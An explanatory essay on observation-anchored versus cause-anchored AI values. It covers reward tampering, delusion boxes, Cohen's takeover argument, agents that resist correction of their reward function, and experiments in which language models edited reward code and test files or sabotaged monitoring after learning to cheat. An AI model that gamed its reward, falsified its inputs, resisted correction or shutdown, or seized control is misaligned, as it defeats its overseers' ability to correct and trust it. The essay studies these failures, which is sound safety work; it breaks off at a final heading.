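# Defining an AI's values by what it observes or by what causes its observations, and how each can be manipulated

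## Two ways to define what an AI should value

An artificial agent is a computer program that uses information about its surroundings to choose actions. Its designers can define success by the information that reaches the agent, such as a camera image or a score, or by the things in the world that the information is about. The choice hardly matters until the agent can make the two disagree, for instance by holding a photograph in front of its own camera. The agent has a reason to do this only if its success depends on the image. But an agent whose success depends on the world has no direct access to the world, so it must rely on beliefs that may be wrong and that other people may have an interest in making wrong.

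### From the world to the reward

Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes the standard model of an agent. At each step the world is in some state, $z_t$, which the agent cannot see. The agent receives an *observation*, $x_t$, which depends on the state but omits much of it, and picks an action, $a_t$. The next state depends on the current state, the action and chance. An observation includes all the input the agent receives at that step, including any reward signal. A *latent cause* is a state of the world, or a feature of one, that the agent does not observe directly and must infer from its input.

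To infer the state of the world, the agent needs a *world model*, an internal account of which observations each state tends to produce and how actions change states. The agent uses the model and its past observations to form a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. It also uses the model to predict where a plan would lead. The model can be wrong. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone with a friendly goal that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the customer's address.

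Reinforcement learning, the main method of training agents by trial and error, adds a number called the reward, which training pushes the agent to increase. The number comes from a *reward function*, the program or learned model that turns information about the world into reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, model the path from world to reward in two steps. In Levine's letters, and in the simplest case, they are

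$$x_t = O(z_t;\,\Theta^O_t), \qquad R_t = R(x_t;\,\Theta^R_t).$$

$\Theta^O_t$ represents everything that determines how the state appears in the observation, including even a sticker on the camera lens. $\Theta^R_t$ represents the current contents of the reward function. The resulting reward is the *observed* reward. Everitt and colleagues distinguish it from the *intended* reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind.

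A definition of success can refer to the number at the end of this path, the observation, or the state at the start. A program cannot take the state of the world itself as an input, so an agent whose definition refers to the state has to use its beliefs about the state instead.

### An apricot on a plate

Eliezer Yudkowsky's illustration, in Arbital's *Environmental goals* (Arbital was an online encyclopedia with many pages on AI alignment), is deliberately small. The builders want an AI to put one apricot on a plate. The AI receives video from a camera pointed at the room, and a reward signal from a person who presses a button on seeing an apricot on the plate. If the person presses the button exactly when an apricot is there, then learning to get the reward and learning to supply the apricot are the same lesson. Yudkowsky lists four ways for them to come apart:

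- The AI makes cheap fake apricots that fool the person.
- The AI gains control of the physical button.
- The AI changes the relation between the button and the signal it receives.
- The AI gains control of the channel that carries the reward signal.

Each item on the list breaks the path from apricot to signal at a point closer to the AI, and the last makes the plate, person and button all irrelevant. Yudkowsky treats them as one problem. The builders meant a real apricot to be the only effective way to produce the signal, but a more capable agent has more ways to produce it. He concludes that a reward button, or any goal that is a simple function of the agent's direct inputs, will stop working as an alignment method once the agent is capable enough.

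A trick like the fake apricot does not require much capability. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a 2017 experiment in which a robot hand was supposed to learn to grasp objects. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one that came closer to the goal. Because all the clips were filmed from one viewpoint, the robot could earn approval by placing its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. It learned to do this by trial and error, repeating whatever the person approved of. The researchers dealt with this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

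### The toy model

Yudkowsky also put the problem in a programmable form. Latent variables $E_1, \ldots, E_n$ describe the room, and $E_1$ is 1 when an apricot is on the plate. The AI's main percept, $S$, is a complicated function of all the $E$s and represents the camera image. The reward, $R$, depends on the $E$s and the AI's action, $A$.

At first the designers restrict the actions. If an action is a list of numbers, for example, they clip each number to between 0 and 0.5. Within that range the AI's actions affect only some of the variables, $E_1$ to $E_m$, and the others stay at zero. While the others are zero, the reward is exactly right:

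$$E_{m+1,t} = \cdots = E_{n,t} = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; R_t = E_{1,t}.$$

The designers then lift the restriction, so the remaining variables can take other values. Some of these values produce reward without an apricot on the plate, and they do so more often than apricots did.

Suppose fetching an apricot takes ten steps and working one of the newly available variables takes one. Over a hundred steps, apricots bring in 10 units of reward and the new source brings in 100. An AI that values $R$ switches to the new source, while an AI that values $E_1$ keeps fetching apricots and may use its new freedom of movement to fetch them faster. Nobody could have told the two apart during the restricted phase, because every reward either of them received was consistent with both. Yudkowsky expected the training methods of the time to produce the AI that switches. The aim is a method that reliably produces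 the AI that values $E_1$, and keeps doing so as the range of actions grows.

In this exercise, the AI must also become able, at some point in training, to interfere with its own later percepts, as a real AI could by putting a television screen in front of its camera. Otherwise, some feature of the image might always track $E_1$ perfectly. An AI that had learned to value that feature would then appear to succeed but would fail in any world that contains screens.

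Yudkowsky noted that nobody had tested the model. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested a related setup, in which agents received a reward resembling a bodily need. The agents could satisfy the need themselves, and the total reward had a proven cap. In both tasks, the trained agents relieved the need and left the task undone, although solving it would have earned more reward at every setting tested. In Yudkowsky's model, the shortcut wins because it yields more reward. This result is somewhat more worrying because it shows that a shortcut can also win when it yields less, presumably because training finds it first. A modest penalty for using the shortcut was enough to get the agents to do the task.

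### Values over inputs and values over causes

*Observation-anchored* values are a function of the AI's inputs, including any reward signal: $U = f(x_1, \ldots, x_N)$. *Cause-anchored* values are a function of the things in the world that the AI infers caused those inputs: $U = f(z_1, \ldots, z_N)$. Yudkowsky draws the same distinction between "sensory" and "causal" goal concepts in Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*. A teacher who shows an AI a strawberry through a webcam means to convey "A certain proximal cause of this sensory data is a strawberry", but the AI may instead learn that a certain arrangement of pixels is a strawberry.

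Suppose an observation-anchored agent and a cause-anchored agent each evaluate a plan to put a screen showing an apricot in front of the camera. Both have the same accurate world model, which predicts an image of an apricot and a bare plate behind the screen. The observation-anchored agent judges the plan by the predicted image and gives it the highest rating. The cause-anchored agent judges it by the predicted plate and gives it the lowest. The observation-anchored agent is not fooled by the screen, so better knowledge of the world would not change its plan.

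In an implementation, the two definitions can differ only in where one component gets its input. *Stable Pointers to Value II* gives the example of a system that learns to build bridges from labelled examples. Its designers can use those examples to train a classifier to recognise bridge-building either in the system's observations or in the state of its world model.

A cause-anchored value must also specify which cause the AI values. In the apricot room, the apricot leads the person to believe there is an apricot, the belief leads them to press the button, and the press produces the reward signal. An AI that valued presses of the physical button would gain nothing from tampering with the wire, but it would still have reason to make fake apricots or seize the button. An AI that valued the person's belief would leave the button alone but still make fake apricots. Only an AI that valued the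 apricot itself would have no use for any of Yudkowsky's four shortcuts.

Levine cautions that an agent trained to maximise a reward often does not adopt that reward as its goal, especially when it later works in conditions unlike those of its training. It may instead pick up another habit or aim that happened to earn reward. Arguments about what an observation-anchored agent would do therefore apply only to agents that really have such values, and we need separate evidence to establish whether a particular system has them.

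### Tampering with a reward and gaming it

Everitt and colleagues define *reward tampering* as an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward. They divide it according to the two steps of the path. In *reward-function tampering*, the agent changes the reward function or its output, or interferes with the human feedback that trains it. In *input tampering*, the reward function is unchanged but receives false information, because the agent has altered how its observations represent the world. Some of these alterations are harmless (an agent that turns its head changes what its camera shows), so the definition covers only changes beyond the range the designers intended. The extreme case is the delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. In the apricot room, if the person with the button counts as the reward function, the fake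 apricots are input tampering and the other three shortcuts are reward-function tampering.

In *reward gaming*, an agent exploits a badly written reward function without tampering with the process. The best-known case, which Dharna and colleagues also retell, is the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Researchers trained an agent on the game's score, which includes points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely, catching fire and ramming other boats, and its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players. The boat really hit the targets, and the score counted them correctly. Cause-anchored values therefore do not in themselves prevent gaming, because an agent that valued hitting the actual targets would circle the lagoon too.

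The border between the two is not sharp. Everitt and colleagues call input tampering a special kind of gaming, in which a tampered input fools the reward function. Other writers draw the line elsewhere, or use the older word *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, reserve *wireheading* for manipulation of the measuring process and treat it as one part of a broader "reward hacking". They make the distinction because the remedies differ. Designers can fix gaming by writing a better reward function, but no rewrite helps against an agent that can overwrite the function or choose what it receives.

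Scores alone don't reveal whether an agent tampered with its observations or gamed its reward, so someone has to look at what the agent did. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models in small grid-based games that track both the reward the model observes and a hidden score for the intended task. In a tomato-watering game, where one square makes every tomato look watered, GPT-5-mini collected an observed reward of 13.26 against a hidden score of 3.41, a gap they call consistent with exploiting the observation channel. In another game, the same model got an observed reward of 28.09 against a hidden score of 13.39 by taking a forbidden shortcut, with no false input.

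### Two meanings of manipulation

An AI can change the thing its values refer to. If its values refer to an apricot being on the plate, that is fine, because putting one there is its job. It becomes a problem when the thing is supposed to be a standard for the AI's work, such as what the programmers want. The AI can then succeed either by doing what the programmers want or by changing them so that they want something easier. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes a hypothetical drug that makes people care only about taking the drug, which such an AI could have a motive to hand out. Manipulation has a wider meaning here than usual. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, and contrasts it with honest, rational persuasion. But open persuasion can also change what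 people want, and an AI that benefits from the change has a motive to bring it about either way.

Someone else can also change the AI's beliefs about the thing its values refer to. Suppose an AI values what its programmers wish, and a stranger sends it a message that appears to come from them. The message deceives the AI without changing the programmers' wishes, so the AI works toward something they never wanted. A common form of this attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI agent will read. The most exotic form is probable environment hacking, in which a distant superintelligence simulates many copies of an AI to change which environment the AI thinks most likely produced its input.

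*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports discussions among thirty experts, who used the word "manipulation" both for a harmful thing an AI agent may do and for something that may happen to an agent and set off failures in other agents that depend on it. These two kinds of manipulation call for different defences, because an AI with perfectly accurate beliefs could still drug its programmers, and an AI with no inclination to influence anybody could still be fooled by a forged message.

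Observation-anchored values are hard to attack through an AI's beliefs. Yudkowsky points out in Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* that programmers can hit a switch the AI senses directly, and the signal has still arrived whatever the AI believes about who or what caused it. But these values also give a capable AI a reason to hit the switch itself. Cause-anchored values remove much of that reason, but they make the AI's conduct depend on whether it has identified the right cause and believes the truth about it. If the cause is a person, how much the AI can change that person also matters.

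## Why an agent that values its observations would falsify them

The case against observation-anchored values has so far rested on examples involving a camera, a screen and a plate. Ring and Orseau made it more general in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined four ideal agents with different goals, each able to rewrite its own inputs, and concluded that three of the four would do so.

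### The delusion box

All four agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a perfectly rational learner. Such an agent starts with every computer program that could be producing its observations and gives each one a prior probability (in AIXI, shorter programs get higher ones). It discards programs that contradict its history of observations and actions, and takes the action with the highest expected future utility. No real computer could run such an agent, but it is useful here because a lack of intelligence can't explain anything it does that its designers did not want.

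The delusion box sits between the world and the agent. At each step the world sends out an observation, $e_t$. The box runs a small program, $d_t$, on it, and the agent receives the result:

$$x_t = d_t(e_t).$$

Every action has two parts, one that programs the box and one that acts on the world. At first the box passes observations through unchanged, and the agent does not know the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume the agent has since explored enough to give the box's existence a high probability, $P(DB)$. The box stands for any shortcut an agent might find in its surroundings, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

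The agents differ in what they value and in how far ahead they look:

- The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and values the total over a fixed number of future steps.
- The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1, once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal. Each step of delay halves the value.
- The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation.
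- The knowledge-seeking agent values ruling out possible worlds. The less prior probability the surviving worlds have between them at some future step, the better.

### When the reinforcement learner uses the box

Let $r$ be the reward per step that the reinforcement learner expects if it leaves the box alone. If the box exists, the agent can program it to output a reward of 1 forever. A plan to use the box is therefore worth at least

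$$P(DB)\cdot 1,$$

even if the plan earns nothing in worlds without a box. A plan to leave the box alone earns $r$ if the box exists. If it does not, the plan cannot earn more than 1, so it is worth at most

$$P(DB)\cdot r + (1-P(DB))\cdot 1 = 1 - P(DB)(1-r).$$

The agent will use the box, at the latest, when the lower limit on the first plan exceeds the upper limit on the second:

$$P(DB) > 1 - P(DB)(1-r) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P(DB) > \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

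An agent that expects $r = 0.5$ from honest work will use the box once it is about 67 percent sure that the box exists. At $r = 0.9$, it must be about 91 percent sure. A higher expected reward from honest work makes the agent wait for stronger evidence, but it removes the motive to use the box only if that reward is already the maximum.

These thresholds also rest on assumptions that strongly favor the designers. They assume that an agent that is wrong about the box loses everything by trying it, and would otherwise have earned the maximum. If the agent instead loses nothing from a failed attempt and goes on earning $r$, trying the box is worth $P(DB) + (1-P(DB))\,r$, which is more than $r$ for any probability above zero, as long as $r$ is below 1. An agent that could test for shortcuts without losing much reward would not wait until it was 67 percent sure.

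The goal-seeker can have even less reason to hesitate. If honest work takes $l$ steps and the shortest convincing series of fake observations takes $k$, Ring and Orseau find that it uses the box no later than when

$$P(DB) > 2^{\,k-l}.$$

With the numbers from Yudkowsky's apricot room, where fetching an apricot takes ten steps and faking one takes one, the threshold is $2^{-9}$, or about 0.2 percent. The agent's utility function can only evaluate the goal through observations, which the box can supply, even if the goal sounds like a fact about the world.

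The prediction-seeker does best when its observations are easy to predict. In a complicated world, it makes many errors before it learns to predict well. It needs fewer errors to become convinced that there is a box somewhere, because many possible worlds contain a box, which makes the existence of a box more probable than any one of those worlds. Once the agent assigns more than half its probability to worlds with a box, it programs the box to produce a predictable sequence, and from then on it makes no mistakes and learns nothing more about the world.

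The reinforcement learner can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of the observation alone, so it does not have to blind itself like this. Ring and Orseau compare its use of the box to human drug use, but note that the learner can still reason and take in information.

They then ask what the agent would do with that ability if the environment could also change the agent's code. In their simplified case, the agent either keeps its code or turns into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output zero. The optimal reinforcement learner can already give itself full reward at every step, so it can lose reward only by losing its code. It therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to survive. This means an agent that has taken over its reward signal has reason to care a great deal about anyone who might reset it, even though it might look harmless.

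### Why the knowledge-seeker declines

Suppose the knowledge-seeker starts with a thousand equally likely worlds, of which 400 contain a delusion box. If it writes its own observations, it can rule out at most the 600 worlds without a box. The other 400 remain possible because a box with the same program would have produced the same observations in each of them. Genuine observations could narrow the thousand down to one. The agent wants to rule out as many worlds as it can, so it values genuine observations more than ones it writes itself.

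Ring and Orseau make this argument for an ideal version of the agent that already knows how its environment will respond to its actions. They expect the learning version to behave similarly. They claim only that the agent will not use the box *consistently*, so it may still use it occasionally. They present all their results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs, although they give proofs where they can.

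The knowledge-seeker is an exception to the pattern. Its values are also observation-anchored, since its utility is a function of its history of actions and observations, but it has no lasting use for false observations because no particular observation satisfies it. It wants to learn as much as possible about where its observations come from, and it learns very little from one it wrote itself.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. I find this hard to accept, because an agent that behaves as designed is useful only if it is designed to do something people want. A knowledge-seeker would put an apricot on a plate only if it were curious about what would happen next. If its designers add a task and define success by what the agent observes, the agent can again succeed by falsifying its observations.

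### Can an agent learn that reward is only a message?

Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner values reward by definition. Designers usually intend reward as a message about something else, such as how well a job went. But Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, conclude that even an idealised agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". It may decide that the sending of the reward itself pleased its designers, and nothing it could observe would prove it wrong.

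In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explained the argument with the example of a magic box. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always accurately measures how good the world is. The builders point a camera at the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the number as its reward. The example gives the builders a perfect measure of what they want so that they cannot have chosen the wrong target.

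The agent has to work out what determines its reward. The *distal* hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and the *proximal* hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera sees. These numbers have always matched in the agent's experience, so both hypotheses fit the data. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.4. If it then receives a reward of 1, the distal hypothesis is false.

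The test will always give this result, because the agent's reward is whatever signal arrives over the wire. The agent ran a sensible experiment and correctly concluded where its reward comes from, which gives it a reason to keep the paper in place.

One of the interviewers suggested that the builders might teach the agent to reject the proximal hypothesis by holding paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. But the builders have to tell it somehow, say by pressing a button. The agent can then adopt a slightly longer proximal hypothesis, that reward is what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. This fits the new data as well as the distal hypothesis does. Cohen thought that enough complications of this kind might make an agent stop considering the proximal hypothesis, and wanted somebody to investigate.

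### What the argument assumes

In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen listed six assumptions and was open about where some of them could fail:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a cheap test when the answer could be worth a lot. Cohen has designed an agent that breaks this assumption, but expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.
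3. It does not start out with an enormous bias towards the distal hypothesis. A chess program probably does have this bias. "I am rewarded for winning" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on planet Earth that evaluates chess games, so the program would never bother to test the theory.
4. Experiments cost little compared with what the agent stands to gain. This fails for a sufficiently short-sighted agent, which would spend most of the time it cares about on the experiment.
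5. Some sequence of actions available to the agent would let it take control of its reward for good. This could fail for an agent that can only affect a sealed room.
6. An advanced agent can beat less capable opponents if winning is possible at all.

The first four assumptions lead to an agent that tests the two hypotheses and settles on something like the proximal one. The last two lead to Cohen's more alarming conclusion, that it would take over the world. An agent that tampers on a small scale risks being noticed and switched off, and would then lose the reward it could have collected over a million years. An agent that is already 99.9999 percent sure of full reward can still gain by raising this to 99.99999 percent, and Cohen sees nothing in its goal that would make the extra security not worth the resources. One interviewer objected that rewriting a line of its own code must be easier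 than conquering the planet. Cohen replied that the agent would still have to stop people from changing the line back or shutting it down.

I think this reasoning is sound for an agent with a very long horizon and watchful overseers. It applies less to tampering that nobody notices or punishes, because the agent loses nothing by it. Language models have already exploited false observations in small test games, without any plan to secure them long term.

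The most important objection is that the agent may not want reward. The interviewers cited two online essays that make this point, including Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target*. Both describe reward as something training uses to select among agents. One interviewer compared this to breeding from the best-behaved dog in each litter, which may produce obedient puppies that never learn anybody was judging them.

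Cohen replied that an agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games has to learn what counts as success in each. It can learn this only from something it observes, such as the score. For the purposes of the argument, whatever the agent treats as evidence about its goal is reward. He also doubted that an agent could become far better than any person at maximising reward without trying to maximise it.

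But an agent can use a score to find out what its goal is without having the score as its goal. Someone learning an unfamiliar game will watch the score to work out the rules, and may still have no interest in editing the file where the game stores it. Cohen's argument assumes that the agent ranks its plans by the score it predicts. Some agents are built to do this. Whether training makes other agents do it is an open question, so Levine's caution about trained agents and their rewards applies here too. An agent that no longer receives any reward after training cannot run the experiment with the paper, although Cohen expects such agents to be of limited use in some settings.

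Human evolution seems to supply a counterexample. It selected people for having descendants, yet most people do not try to have as many as possible. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and works only through real lives, and sperm banks have not existed long enough to change what people want. A training algorithm with a good world model could simulate a world with sperm banks, find which behaviour scores best there, and adjust the agent in advance. This reasonably explains why future training might produce more single-minded reward-seekers than evolution did, but it is a forecast about training methods and does not follow from the magic box.

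Cohen was also asked about using other advanced AIs as guards. If the guards satisfy the same assumptions, they would also want to control their own rewards. The agent could offer to secure everyone's reward permanently, and the guards would have no reason to refuse.

### Judging plans with the present reward function

One repair deals directly with agents that rank plans by predicted reward. A standard reinforcement learner asks how much reward it will receive in the future, so a plan that replaces the reward function with a more generous one looks excellent. The designers can instead have the agent predict what will happen in the world and score this with the reward function it has *now*. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-RF optimisation*, where RF stands for reward function. For an agent making a decision at step $k$, it changes the quantity to maximise from

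$$\sum_{t>k} R(z_t;\,\Theta^R_t) \qquad\text{to}\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(z_t;\,\Theta^R_k).$$

The only difference is one subscript. $\Theta^R_t$ is whatever the reward function contains at the future step $t$, which the agent may be able to change. $\Theta^R_k$ is what it contains at the moment of decision, and no action can change the past. (For the moment, the reward function can read the true state of the world, $z_t$.)

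Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who may have been the first to encounter the problem. *Gödel Machines* describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program could also rewrite its definition of "useful", so it matters which definition it uses to judge the change. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) also discusses agents of this kind. Its *observation-utility* agents apply a utility function to their history of actions and observations instead of receiving a reward from outside.

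The repair requires a reward function that the agent can apply to imaginary situations. That is easy if the function is a program. But if a person gives the reward by pressing a button, the agent cannot ask them about each of the million futures it is considering, so the designers first have to build a model of the person's judgments.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues compare the possible designs in a small grid. An agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its designers want diamonds there and no rocks. At each step, the agent's reward is

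$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

The two multipliers should be $+1$ for diamonds and $-1$ for rocks, but they start reversed by mistake. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects them. Two other squares represent the multipliers, and stepping on one flips the sign of its multiplier. The designers assume that the agent will neither avoid the user nor step on the multiplier squares.

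Three simple plans show how the designs come apart. The table gives the reward per step once the objects are in place.

| Plan | Scored by the future reward function | Scored by the present reward function | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, then deliver a diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user and deliver a rock | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Set both multipliers to +1 and deliver one of each | 2 | 0 | 0 |

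A standard agent uses the first column of scores and picks the last plan, which is reward-function tampering. It changes the multipliers so that everything counts in its favour, then collects both rocks and diamonds.

An agent that uses the present reward function gains nothing from this, because under that function the diamond would only cancel out the rock. It also avoids the user, because it can foresee that after the correction it would start collecting diamonds, which its present reward function counts as a loss. So it stays away from both the user and the multipliers and fills the goal area with rocks. Everitt and colleagues call this kind of agent *TI-considering*. TI stands for time inconsistency, which means that an agent's preferred plan changes when its reward function does. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that agents in general would try to preserve their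 goals, because changed goals would lead them to act against their present ones.

The agent no longer tampers to get easy reward, but it now resists correction. This is useful when its reward function is right, because the agent will protect the function against accidents. Here the function is wrong, so the agent will also resist attempts to fix it.

The third design, a *TI-ignoring* agent, also scores plans with its present reward function, but plans as if that function will keep choosing all its future actions. It therefore expects that meeting the user will not affect what happens next, and has no reason to avoid the user. In the grid, the user stands on the direct route to the rocks, so the agent crosses the user's square on its way to fetch one. This corrects its multipliers, and the agent makes its next plan with the corrected function. It then delivers diamonds, as its designers intended.

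The idea comes from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that do not resist interruption. It works because the agent has a useful false belief about its own future. The agent is also indifferent to correction, so the good outcome depends on where the user is standing. If the user had been in a far corner, the agent would have had no reason to go there and would have delivered rocks.

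### Which assumptions the repair needs

Everitt and colleagues derive these results from causal diagrams. An agent can have a motive to change something as a means to reward only if a causal chain runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to the reward it is trying to maximise. For the standard agent, a short chain runs from its action to the next reward function and on to the next reward. Scoring plans with the present reward function breaks this chain, but leaves a longer one in which the next reward function affects the agent's next action, which affects the world, which the present function then scores. Unlike a TI-ignoring agent, a TI-considering agent takes this longer chain into account.

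A chain is necessary for a motive but not sufficient, so Everitt and colleagues say only that a standard agent *may* have a reason to tamper. If its reward function already gave the maximum in every state, for instance, it would have nothing to gain.

Three assumptions keep other chains out of the diagrams:

- The reward function is *private*: its contents do not directly affect the rest of the world. This fails if other people or AIs inspect the function before deciding whether to cooperate, since the agent could then change it to make a good impression.
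- It is *state-based*: it scores what happens in the world, and does not give points for having a particular reward function later.
- It is *uninformative*: its contents tell the agent nothing about how the world will develop. This fails if the agent could learn something useful by changing the function and watching how the user reacts.

If all three assumptions hold, a TI-considering agent can only want to preserve its reward function. A TI-ignoring agent has no motive to influence the function at all if just the first two hold. The third is unnecessary because the agent plans as if it would never see its later reward functions. Everitt and colleagues accept that real systems will often violate these assumptions to some degree, and suggest judging case by case how much that matters.

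The learning algorithm, which programmers usually choose for other reasons, could affect whether an agent resists correction. Some versions of SARSA, which evaluates actions by what the agent actually does next, may naturally produce TI-considering agents. Q-learning, which evaluates actions by the best next step according to its current estimates, may naturally produce TI-ignoring ones.

### Fake diamonds

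So far the reward function has been able to read the true state of the world. A real one has to rely on observations, and then the repaired agent maximises

$$\sum_{t>k} R(x_t;\,\Theta^R_k).$$

The agent can no longer gain by changing $\Theta^R$, but it can still choose what goes into $x_t$. If it puts a picture of an apricot in front of the camera, it still receives the maximum reward from its current, unaltered reward function. Ring and Orseau had already noted that being a Gödel machine would not stop an agent from using the delusion box.

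Everitt and colleagues show the problem in a second version of the grid. The agent can now see only four squares, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. Stepping on a special square adds a fake diamond to its view, which stays there as the agent moves, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. An agent that maximizes reward covers all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then walks to the goal area. It gets the reward without changing the reward function or delivering a diamond.

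A self-driving car could similarly exploit a bug in its GPS receiver. If its reward depends on appearing to have arrived, and the bug makes it appear so, the car can stop driving and still get the reward.

An agent of this kind has a reason not to tamper if it shares its observations with the reward function, because every fake diamond covers something it might need to see to keep acting in the world. Designers remove this restraint if they give the reward function a separate camera, though doing so might seem like a sensible precaution. The agent can then fool that camera and keep its own view clear, much as the reinforcement learner with the delusion box could rewrite its reward and still see everything else.

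### Rewarding the whole history

A single image cannot show whether the diamond in it is real, but the events leading up to the image might. If a diamond appears just after the agent steps on the square that adds fake ones, there is good reason to doubt that it is real. This suggests giving the reward function the agent's whole history of observations and actions, not just the latest observation.

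Everitt and colleagues prove that this can work in principle. Suppose there is some fixed rule, $\pi$, which reliably completes the task by choosing each action from the history so far. The designers can then define reward as

$$R_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i = \pi(x_1, a_1, \ldots, x_i) \text{ for every } i \le t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The agent gets reward for as long as it has done exactly what $\pi$ would have done. In the second grid, that means moving one step up, then one step right, and then stopping, which delivers the diamond. Fake diamonds don't help, because the agent has to step on the special square to get them, and the history includes that step as an action $\pi$ would not have taken. The agent can change what its camera shows, but the reward function does not receive the agent's past actions through the camera.

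However, nobody can write this reward function without already knowing how to do the task, and someone who knows that could program the agent to follow $\pi$ directly. People use reinforcement learning because they can recognise a good result more easily than they can work out how to get it. They want a reward function that rewards success however the agent achieves it, so the function must distinguish every honest way of doing the task from every dishonest one, including ways its designers never thought of. The proof shows that a suitable function exists but gives no method for finding a useful one.

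Most utility functions of the history would not stop an agent from falsifying its observations. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, discusses an earlier proposal to replace AIXI's sum of rewards with a single utility for the entire sequence of actions and observations. It objects that such a function still takes in only what the agent can see, so the agent would still falsify its input. For example, a utility function that searches the whole history for signs of diamonds can still accept fake ones. This is compatible with the proof, because the function in the proof avoids the problem only by prescribing every move.

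Even the prescriptive version may fail in an unpredictable or unfamiliar environment, where there may be no fixed rule that reliably does the task unless the observations reveal something about how the task is going. The history also cannot protect the reward function from being changed. Once an agent has installed a new function, the old one can no longer be used to withhold reward for the change, so designers would have to combine the history with something like current-RF optimisation.

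Giving utilities to entire histories also raises a mathematical difficulty. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to a wider class of utility functions and have to deal with hypotheses that predict only the beginning of a history. Some researchers interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. The designers then have to assign a utility to histories that break off, and the agent's attitude to its own survival may depend on that utility.

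Writing a reward function over a long history is also awkward. An agent with a world model already summarizes that history in its beliefs about the current state of the world. A reward function based on those beliefs can depend on whether the agent believes there is a diamond in the goal area, instead of whether the camera shows one.

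## Tampering measured in trained AI systems

The imagined agents with a delusion box use it because their designers defined success by what the agents observe. Developers don't define a language model's goals so directly. The model first learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward. Only experiments can show whether this training produces models that tamper, and what those models are trying to achieve when they do.

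The experiments are hard to compare, partly because many researchers call every kind of cheating "reward hacking", including gaming, tampering and looking up the answers. Many of the best-known cases also come from tests that give a model a score but no reward. A model that rewrites the scoring program in such a test does what a reward tamperer would do, but the score does not change the model.

### Editing the reward code

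In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained Claude models on tasks that were easy to game, beginning with ones that rewarded flattery. They then gave the models a task where the models could edit the code that calculated their reward. In rare cases the models tampered with this reward function, although no earlier task had rewarded doing so. Alignment researcher Alex Turner gives the count as 8 in 33,000 trials.

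Tampering can become routine when training rewards it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two openly available models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks. The reward depended on unit tests, short programs that check whether code gives the right results, and nothing penalised a model for how it passed them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models learned to edit the test files. Because the tests were part of the reward function, this is also reward-function tampering, and here it brought the models real reward.

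In November 2025, Anthropic studied the side effects of learning to cheat in the kind of reinforcement learning it uses for its products. The study counted any exploit of the grading tests as reward hacking, so its results do not separate gaming from tampering. Its main finding, as summarised in Rogero's survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), was that models that learned to cheat became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

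The most successful remedy in that study was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model could still cheat for reward, but the bad behaviour spread much less to other tasks. Rogero notes that nobody understands well why this works, and that later research found gaps in it. Still, it is evidence that the rewarded behaviour does not by itself determine what a model learns. Cheating for reward can teach a model either to follow instructions or to ignore them, depending on whether it had permission to cheat.

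### A model that grades its own work

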